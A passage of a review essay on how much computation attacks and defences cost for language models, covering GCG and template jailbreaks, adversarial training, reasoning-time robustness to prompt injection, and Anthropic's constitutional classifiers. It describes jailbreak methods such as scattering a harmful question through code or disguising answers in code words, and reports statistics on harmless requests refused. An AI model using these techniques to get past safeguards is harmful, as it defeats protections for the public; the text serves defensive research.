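- deciding which of two words is longer.

A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests. The attack success rate counts only inputs that a model handled correctly before the attack, so mistakes caused by weak ability do not count as successful attacks.

### The cost of attacking one input

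Howe and colleagues used three automated attacks that each add a short string of tokens to the input. GCG, the strongest, needs the model's weights. BEAST needs only the model's output scores, and RandomToken is a weak baseline. By a rough count from their settings, one step takes as much computation as 131 forward passes through the model for GCG, 49 for BEAST and one for RandomToken. Against models without adversarial training, they ran ten steps of GCG on the easier tasks, 25 of BEAST and up to 1,280 of RandomToken. Each attack therefore used at most the equivalent of about 1,300 forward passes per input.

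A forward pass takes more compute on a larger model, so the same attack does too. To compare sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues divided an attack's compute by the compute used for the model's pretraining, its original training on general text. A Pythia model with $N$ parameters took about $6 \times N \times 3\times10^{11} = 1.8\times10^{12}N$ FLOPs to pretrain. One step of GCG on a 100-token input takes about $131 \times 2 \times 100 \times N = 26{,}200N$ FLOPs. The $N$ cancels, so a step uses about $1.5\times10^{-8}$ of the pretraining compute at every size.

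These are small amounts of computation. For the model with 6.7 billion parameters, a millionth of pretraining is about $1.2\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, which would take about 12 seconds on a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second.

The attack success rate rose smoothly as attackers spent more. Howe and colleagues describe the trend with a power law for the odds of success:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^{a}$$

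Here $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the compute spent on the attack, and $a$ and $c$ are fitted constants. If $a$ were 1, an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time would need 99 times as much compute to succeed half the time. A smaller $a$ means that extra compute helps the attacker less. Larger models often had a smaller $a$, but size made almost no difference for GCG on the password and word-length tasks, and in one set of BEAST attacks on spam classifiers the larger models had a larger $a$.

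### Size without safety training

Among models not trained to resist attacks, larger ones are not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On word length, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were also more robust on some tasks but not on others, and the differences between them were smaller.

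The exception was the refusal task, where every increase in size made Qwen2.5 harder to attack. Those were chat models that had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which collects findings on how safety problems change with model size, lists an earlier study that fits this explanation. People found it harder to make larger models misbehave if the models had been trained on human ratings of their answers, but size made little difference without that training.

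Other results in Canale's review are less encouraging. One study of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters found no correlation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families. Another found that larger models need fewer examples of bad behaviour in a long prompt before they copy it. Developers therefore cannot assume that a larger model will be harder to jailbreak.

### Adversarial training in rounds

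Mądry and colleagues attacked every batch of images during training. Doing the same with GCG would take far too much compute, so Howe and colleagues started from the finished classifiers and trained them in rounds.

1. Attack 200 training examples using the current model and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest unaltered. Favour attacked examples that are recent or that the model still gets wrong.
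3. Train the model on these examples and save a copy for testing.
4. Repeat with a stronger attack, going from 8 steps of GCG to 64 over the whole run.

Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. The models also resisted a 128-step attack, twice as long as any attack used in their training.

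Nearly all the computation goes into finding the attacks. With 8 steps, attacking 200 examples takes about 210,000 forward passes, while training on 1,000 examples takes the equivalent of about 3,000 passes. In the last round, with 64 steps, the search takes more than 500 times as much computation as the training. For comparison, ten-step PGD multiplies the computation for a training step on images by about 11, counted the same way.

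Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, and therefore fewer attacked examples. But each round took so much more compute that they used more FLOPs in total.

A method that finds attacks with less computation could greatly reduce this total. The attacks in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) and *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper et al., 2024) change the numbers that represent the text inside the model, not the text itself. A gradient step can adjust all these numbers at once, much as PGD adjusts pixels. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, which is about as much computation as three forward passes, compared with 131 for GCG.

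The saving is useful only if the robustness carries over to attacks that someone can type, because a change to the model's internal numbers may not correspond to any real text. Howe and colleagues consider these methods more efficient than GCG and think they could shift the balance towards defenders, but did not test them.

### Robustness to unfamiliar attacks

Developers rarely know which attacks their models will face, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks not used in training. Training against GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, but training against the weak RandomToken attack gave poor protection against GCG. It reduced GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited even less.

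The position of the attack mattered more. During training, the added tokens always came at the end of the input. When Howe and colleagues put them 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness, but small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put the tokens at the start, no model of any size resisted reliably, though they ran this test only once for each model because it took a lot of compute.

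This failure is serious for a defender because an attacker can easily move the added text. It also suggests that some of the measured robustness came from a shortcut. A spam classifier can resist these attacks by learning to give less weight to the last few words, which would explain why five rounds were enough and why the training helped so little when the added text came first. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models rely on such simple rules, and large models' better results in the 90% test suggest that scale helps a model learn something more general.

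### Doubling the compute on both sides

To compare attackers and defenders directly, Howe and colleagues fixed the attack success rate at 2%. They then plotted how much compute GCG needed to reach that rate against how much the defender had spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the curves had a slope below 1 for every model size they studied. In symbols, for a model of fixed size,

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s<1$$

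where $A$ is the attack compute per input and $D$ the total defence compute.

No single value for $s$ is reported, so 0.5 serves here as an illustration. If the defender doubles $D$, the attacker needs $2^{0.5} \approx 1.4$ times as much compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time. To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender has to use four times as much, and to raise it tenfold, a hundred times as much. If both sides double their compute, the attacker succeeds more often. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not covered.

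Howe and colleagues still think that defence could win in the long run because, with the share of pretraining compute spent on defence held fixed, attacking a larger model generally takes a larger share of that model's pretraining compute. If this continues, attacking one input will eventually take more compute than the whole of the adversarial training, even though the slope of each model's curve stays below 1.

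That crossover is a long way off. In the spam chart that Howe and colleagues use for this argument, defences use 0.01% to 1% of pretraining compute. Attacks on one input use between a hundred-millionth and a millionth of pretraining compute, at least a hundred times less than any of those defences. The curves stop at models with 6.7 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading ones, so the crossover is an extrapolation.

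A developer trains the defence once, but an attacker must use compute on every input. In one comparison on spam, an attack using a millionth of pretraining compute succeeded half the time against Pythia models without adversarial training. After adversarial training that used ten millionths of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. An attacker would need more than ten attempts on average for each success, which would take roughly as much compute as the entire defence. Getting thousands of spam emails past a filter would therefore take far more compute than defending it.

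This advantage disappears if the attacker needs only one success, such as a single dangerous set of instructions, or can reuse an attack. Howe and colleagues searched for a new string for every input, which makes each attack strong but takes a lot of compute. An attacker has to find a jailbreak that works on many requests only once, and other people can then use it without repeating the search.

### How defence costs grow with model size

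Canale estimates how much defence compute a larger model needs. The work is an October 2026 preprint by one independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. It uses public data from Howe and colleagues, and Canale registered the method of analysis before examining any outcome in those data. Registration prevents a researcher from choosing the method that gives the best result, although the published charts had already shown the general pattern.

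Canale measured the compute, including that used to search for attacks, needed to reduce the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack to 10%. The rate had to stay there at the next test, and accuracy on unaltered inputs had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value. The main analysis used eight Pythia spam classifiers, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs each. All 16 runs reached the target.

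The compute needed for defence grew with model size $N$ as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much defence compute, with a range of 2.6 to 6 times across the interval. The number of training examples fell as $N^{-0.42}$, so the larger model needs only about 38% as many examples, even though its defence takes more compute.

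| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Extra defence compute for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19–0.78 | 3.1 times |
| Password match | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15–0.54 | 2.2 times |

Pretraining compute for these models grows in proportion to $N$, faster than the compute needed for defence on any of the four tasks. On spam, the defence took about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. If those shares also applied to a $500 million training run, the defence would cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million. Nobody has tested this at such a scale, and that amount would cover only one task and one kind of attack. Still, adversarial training adds less than 1% to training compute here, whereas it multiplies the compute needed to train an image classifier.

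The result supports the optimistic part of Howe and colleagues' argument. The compute needed for a 128-step attack grows in proportion to the size of the model. When the model becomes ten times as large, the defender needs about four times as much compute to hold the success rate at 10%, while the attacker needs ten times as much for an attack that works no better. The defender also needs compute to train the larger model, but a developer who was going to build it anyway would use that compute regardless.

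The exponent may be too low because the training procedure changed with size. To spend similar amounts of compute on each model, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest ones five. The small models therefore trained for longer against weak attacks, which probably raised their costs and made costs appear to grow more slowly with size than they do. For the four smallest models, which all followed the same schedule, Canale got an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the original exponent is too low. Weak evidence also suggests that costs rise faster among the larger models, so the formula may underestimate costs for models larger than those tested.

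Canale also analysed models trained against RandomToken. None of them reached the 10% target against GCG at any point in training, so no exponent can be calculated for them. Their lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. A developer who trains against a weak attack to save money may never get a robust enough model.

### Cheap attacks on larger models

In *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026), Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues compared how much computation different attacks on chat models require. They argue that a success rate after a fixed number of attempts is misleading when some attempts need far more computation than others. They instead measure the average number of FLOPs an attacker uses before half the harmful requests have succeeded.

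They tested GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, a low-compute set of ready-made templates. Each GCG step again takes about 131 forward passes, plus the generation of the answer. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite each request, while a template attempt needs only one answer from the target. The compute for all three also includes a judge, another language model that decides whether an answer is harmful. The results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 are below, with compute in trillions of FLOPs and success rates after ten steps.

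| Parameters | GCG compute | PAIR compute | Template compute | GCG success | PAIR success | Template success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 97% | 94% |

The cost of reaching 50% success rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for GCG, but only 2.8-fold for the templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that greater model size protects well against expensive attacks but poorly against cheap ones.

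The success rates support this conclusion better than the costs do. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so most of the 20-fold rise comes from running a bigger model. The template cost rose slowly partly because the judge has 8 billion parameters regardless of the target's size. Against the smallest model, the judge makes up nearly all the cost of an attempt. An attacker who reads the answers doesn't need a judge.

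The absolute compute figures also need checking. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the judge reads at least 1,800 tokens on average, which would take about 29 trillion FLOPs per verdict, yet they report only 8.2 trillion for the whole template attack on the smallest model. The success rates do not depend on this calculation, and a template still worked on 94% of requests to the largest model.

An attacker can also avoid the cost of optimizing an attack on a large model by preparing it on a small one. Ehghaghi and colleagues created GCG strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them against Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. The strings succeeded on 15% of requests, and spending more on the small model did not raise the rate much. Even this low rate weakens the argument that larger models will become too expensive to attack.

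Safety training had uneven effects, as it did in the position tests by Howe and colleagues. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version given extra safety training on attacks written in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but the rate for templates only fell from 86% to 83%, and GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. For the version with extra training, the effort needed to reach 50% success with templates also varied about fivefold between categories of harm, which an average over all requests would not show. Cybercrime was among the categories that needed the least effort.

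The study's largest model has only 8 billion parameters, and its GCG attack ran for only ten steps, while Howe and colleagues ran theirs for up to 128. The automated judge can also mislabel answers. None of the attacks adapted to a particular defence, and Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks beat 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time. The true success rates could therefore be higher.

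Neither study covers every defense a developer can use. Howe and colleagues note that companies also use safeguard classifiers, and cite evidence that letting a model compute for longer before it answers can make it more robust.

### Effects on ordinary ability

Howe and colleagues found that the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training. By contrast, the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost about eight percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

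The difference probably comes from the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can change every pixel, so a robust network has to ignore fine detail that is useful for classifying ordinary images. Here the attacker adds 10 or 25 tokens and leaves the original text in place, so a model can learn to ignore the additions without losing any information about the email or review. The test of ability is also narrow, because each classifier does only one task. Howe and colleagues did not measure whether the training damaged the model's other abilities.

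Chat models have more abilities that training could weaken. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training made large reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, worse at reasoning. The training taught the models to handle harmful requests safely but did not use attacks like GCG, so the result applies to safety training in general rather than adversarial training in particular.

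The loss may depend on model size and training method. According to Canale, an early study found that training on human ratings made a model worse at some standard language tests, but that mixing in ordinary pretraining data greatly reduced the damage. A later study found that such training harmed models below about 10 billion parameters but improved the test results of models with 13 and 52 billion. If adversarial training follows the same pattern, the developers of the largest models would lose the least, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

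Training for ability can also weaken robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The templates succeeded on 50% of harmful requests after the model was trained on example answers, 67% after it was trained on preferences between answers, and 90% after the final stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems that a program can check. A developer who tests a model's resistance to jailbreaks midway through training therefore has to test it again before release.

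## Measurements of what defences cost in use

Adversarial training increases the compute needed to train a model, but the finished model needs no more compute per answer than an ordinary model of the same size. Other defences use extra compute for every answer, so their total compute grows with use. Some also make a model refuse harmless requests, which makes it less useful to users.

### Voting over noisy copies

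Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wanted a defence that no later attack could break, because stronger attacks had already broken many published ones. Randomized smoothing, which others had proposed before them, works with any image classifier. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and answers with the label that gets the most votes. Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest guarantee that the vote shares alone can support. No attack that moves the image by less than a distance $R$ can change the winning label, where

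$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The classifier gives the winning label to a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

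Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and the other 10% "dog". Then $R$ = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The proof works by finding the classifier that would be easiest to attack.

1. Many different classifiers would label 90% of the noisy copies "cat". The most vulnerable has a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to the attacker's change.
2. If 10% of the copies fall beyond that boundary, it must lie 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64.
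3. An attacker who moves the image by 0.64 towards the boundary puts it exactly on the line. Half the noisy copies then fall on each side, and the vote is tied.
4. After any smaller change "cat" still has a majority, and every other classifier with the same vote shares is at least as hard to attack.

The guarantee covers fairly small changes. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 can change one pixel value by 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each. RobustBench's budget for ImageNet allows a change of 4 levels in each of the 150,528 values of a standard photograph, a distance of about 6.1.

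In the table below, certified accuracy is the share of ImageNet photographs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that no change to the photograph within the stated distance will alter the label.

| Guaranteed distance | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Certified accuracy | Noise ($\sigma$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
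| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise makes it possible to prove robustness over longer distances, but it destroys detail that the classifier needs. For comparison, the ordinary ImageNet network in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments had 76.0% clean accuracy.

Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to measure its lead. This procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false guarantee, and it took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. A prediction without a guarantee needed about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet.

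Extra copies have sharply diminishing returns. Even when every copy gets the same label, the largest provable distance is only about 1.5$\sigma$ with 100 copies and about 3.8$\sigma$ with 100,000. A thousand times the computation therefore extends that distance by a factor of about 2.5.

Using fewer copies saves computation, but the classifier then declines to answer more often because the vote is too close to be sure of the winner. It declined for 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied. The classifier then often gives no answer, which could be a serious failure in a car.

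Whether smoothing or adversarial training uses less computation depends on how many images the network classifies after training. Bartoldson and colleagues count adversarial training as adding the equivalent of 24 forward passes each time the network trains on an image. This adds up to 120 million extra passes over 100 epochs of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Smoothing by voting over 100 copies of an image adds 99 passes to every prediction, so with a network of the same size, it adds more computation than adversarial training after about 1.2 million predictions. With a full guarantee for every answer, it would do so after about 1,200. Smoothing therefore suits a system that makes few, important decisions much better than a popular service.

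### More reasoning before the answer

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini are harder to attack when they write out more intermediate steps before answering. Unlike adversarial training, this extra reasoning doesn't require the developer to know which attacks to expect. It takes more computation and time, but it also tends to improve ordinary answers, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

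Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for their tasks. In the simplest tasks, the prompt contained a maths problem and a marked block of text that the model had to ignore. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer or multiply it by 7. One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a language model that revised its attack up to 25 times using the target's responses.

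On these maths tasks, the attack success rate approached zero as the target reasoned for longer, for any fixed amount of attacker effort. It sometimes rose first, because a model that reasoned very little could not follow the attacker's instruction to multiply by 7. Extra reasoning also helped on a more realistic task, in which the model had to answer a question from a web page containing injected instructions to output "COMPROMISED". In most settings, the attack success rate fell to zero.

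Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They kept trying until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. Zaremba and colleagues then tried each of these prompts at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
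| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level doubled the attackers' work compared with the lowest. This is useful, but a person still succeeded after about 23 attempts, whereas attacks on the maths tasks had near-zero success rates. Reused prompts worked about equally often at the top three levels, with differences of one or two prompts out of 80.

Extra reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous. The automated attacker could remove the obvious bad intent from a harmful request and ask for the same information as general education. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring, because the reworded request may no longer break any rule. This is partly fair, but the attacker still gets information that has both harmless and harmful uses, and more reasoning about a vague rule will not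 settle what it forbids.

Some attacks also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and left it more vulnerable, although the prompt mostly failed on o1-preview. A developer can watch for unusually short reasoning. But except at the lowest reasoning level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the typical case, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. More reasoning on average therefore does not protect every answer.

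### When the reasoning is visible or can trigger actions

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model was about to stop early, they inserted "Wait" to make it continue, and when the budget ran out they made it answer.

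When Wu and colleagues judged only the final answers, longer reasoning usually helped. The share of prompt injections that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts explicitly told the model to ignore other instructions or to protect the secret, and the researchers think longer reasoning helped it apply those rules. As in the OpenAI experiments, extra reasoning made almost no difference to how the model handled harmful requests.

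These gains took 160 times as much reasoning compute, as the reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, a model with 32 billion parameters uses about $6\times10^{12}$ FLOPs for 100 tokens and $10^{15}$ for 16,000. A developer who already pays for long reasoning to get better answers gets the extra robustness free, but few developers would pay that much for robustness alone, even as compute gets cheaper.

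The results reversed when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning text instead of the final answer. For R1-Qwen-14B, the reasoning showed no trace of the attacker's instruction in about 90% of injection tests at 100 tokens, but in fewer than 20% at 16,000. Part of the effect arises because more tokens give more chances for a leak, just as more attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed. If each token had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000.

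How much this matters depends on the attack. Someone who injects an instruction usually wants the model to act on it, so the instruction may do no harm if it only appears in the reasoning, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. But a password or instructions for making a weapon are leaked if they appear in visible reasoning, whatever the final answer says. Many companies hide the reasoning, partly for this reason, but hiding it isn't completely reliable. In a public competition, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

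Hiding the reasoning also doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call outside programs while reasoning, then tested them with injected instructions. Phi-4-reasoning made no unsafe call in 100% of cases with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in only about 87% with 8,000. This is early evidence, because the models only wrote out the calls and had no real tools to run them. But it shows why OpenAI's web-page result may not carry over to agents. That test counted an attack as failed if the final answer was clean, whereas an agent that sends an email halfway through its reasoning cannot take it back.

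### Reasoning helps robust models more

Longer reasoning worked poorly against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that in OpenAI's tests of a version of o1 that accepts images, the highest level of reasoning only reduced the success rate of attacks from 46% to 39%. The images came from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool a different company's model.

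McDonald and colleagues suspected that a model needs some robustness before reasoning can help, because it cannot reason correctly about an image it has badly misread. The team compared three related models on Attack-Bard, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and on the original versions of the same photographs. Brian Bartoldson, who led the CIFAR-10 scaling study, also led this work.

| Adversarial training | Originals, no reasoning | Originals, reasoning | Attacked, no reasoning | Attacked, reasoning |
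|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked images, reasoning added 6.5 percentage points for the ordinary model, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 11 for the heavily trained one. Only the last two gains were statistically significant by the team's test. However, the largest and smallest gains differ by nine images out of 200, so this table alone is weak evidence that robust models benefit more.

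McDonald and colleagues got clearer results with a stronger attack, running PGD with full access to each model and a very large budget of 64/255. They increased the defender's computation crudely, by adding up to five copies of a sentence that contradicted the attacker's false answer. Against the heavily trained model, the average number of steps the attack needed rose from 25 with no such sentence to 63 with five. Against the ordinary model, it rose only from 6 to 7. At a smaller budget of 16/255, the lightly trained model also benefited, with the average rising from 19 to 27. A few dozen extra steps are easy for an attacker to run, so these figures show which models gain from extra computation but not that any of them is secure.

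Inference compute therefore seems to add to adversarial training instead of replacing it, at least for images. A developer who wants the full benefit needs both, and the robust models still lose some clean accuracy. With reasoning, the heavily trained model got 72.5% of the original photographs right, and the ordinary one got 82.0%. The heavily trained model's score is still slightly better than the ordinary model's score without reasoning, so a developer can recover the lost accuracy if users will wait for the answer.

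### Screening requests and answers

A safeguard classifier can take far less computation than thousands of extra reasoning tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair developed at Anthropic to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the model's answer as it is being written and can stop the answer at any token.

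Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less useful. To train the classifiers, the team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model then generated examples of both kinds, and the team altered them using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak methods.

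The best-known result comes from a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, too much for it to be sold. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

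Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version of the classifiers from a smaller model and limited it to chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks they had kept out of training, the attack success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. The classifiers increased the computation for each answer by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points.

The thousands of hours of human testing do not apply to the version with few refusals, although the two sets of results are often quoted together. Unlike automated tests, which reuse a fixed collection of tricks, human testers change their approach when something fails. This difference matters because many published defences have failed against attacks adapted to them, as Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025. The refusal figure is also rough, since 0.38% of the 5,000 conversations sampled is only 19.

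### How the second version became cheaper

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described two ways around the older design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a long computer program and ask the model to reassemble them. Or the attacker could have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that a classifier that read only the answer would not flag it.

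Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each part of the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation than the pair. They then reduced the computation in three ways.

- They rebuilt the classifier from a newer small model and improved the software that runs it, which cut the cost to about a third.
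- They put a smaller classifier in front, about a third as expensive, which read everything and passed on only the suspicious 10% or so. It could afford many false alarms because it sent exchanges for a second check and did not refuse them.
- They replaced that smaller classifier with a linear probe, which reads numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer.

The last change saved so much because the small classifier had come to account for about 77% of the classifiers' compute. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute on each exchange it checks, it averages 0.10 units across all traffic, because only a tenth of exchanges reach it. The small one checks every exchange and uses about 0.33 units on each.

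A linear probe multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion FLOPs per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe scores the exchange token by token. A harmful exchange often starts harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to give that harmless start a high harm score. Cunningham and colleagues gave most of the weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could score the start low without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a refusal.

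In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and a weighted average of their two scores determines the outcome. The average works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that gets useful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

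| Design | Relative computation | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system uses 40 times less compute than their own exchange classifier. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. If that pair added 23.7% to the compute needed for an answer, as the 2025 version did, the new system adds about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, because both the classifiers and the models they protect have changed.

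The large saving in computation is convincing, but the gain in robustness is less certain. People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious jailbreak, and none that answered all eight questions. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would be a roughly 12% chance of seeing one or none. The payments, target questions and protected models also varied between tests. The data support the claim that the system now needs much less computation without being noticeably weaker.

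Anthropic designed these systems, ran the tests and scored the results, although it paid outsiders to do the attacking. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions. Experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with a small classifier in front, using automated tools and considerable effort. The 5 in 569,000 figure therefore understates what a skilled and determined attacker could do to that design.

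Jailbreaks may also worsen the answers attackers get. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, which it normally answered with 74.2% accuracy. Under two jailbreaks that scattered the question and disguised the answer, accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

### Harmless requests refused

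A refusal rate of 0.38% means 3,800 refusals per million requests, and one of 0.05% means 500. Cunningham and colleagues present the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% as an improvement over the 2025 system, but their new architecture explains little of it. Their own version of the older pair refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the drop must have come from other changes, such as different training data, thresholds or traffic. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. They measured its rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the share of harmless requests refused could be lower.

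An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. A chemistry student may ask about toxic chemicals every day, though most people never do. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A developer who reports only the overall rate can make a defence appear to have almost no effect on legitimate users, even when a small group of them receives most of the unwarranted refusals.

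Wider coverage may also mean more refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapon instead of chemical weapons alone, the system refused about 1.74% of real traffic. That version still covered only weapons, so it was not designed to stop, for example, a prompt injection that tells an agent to forward someone's private email.
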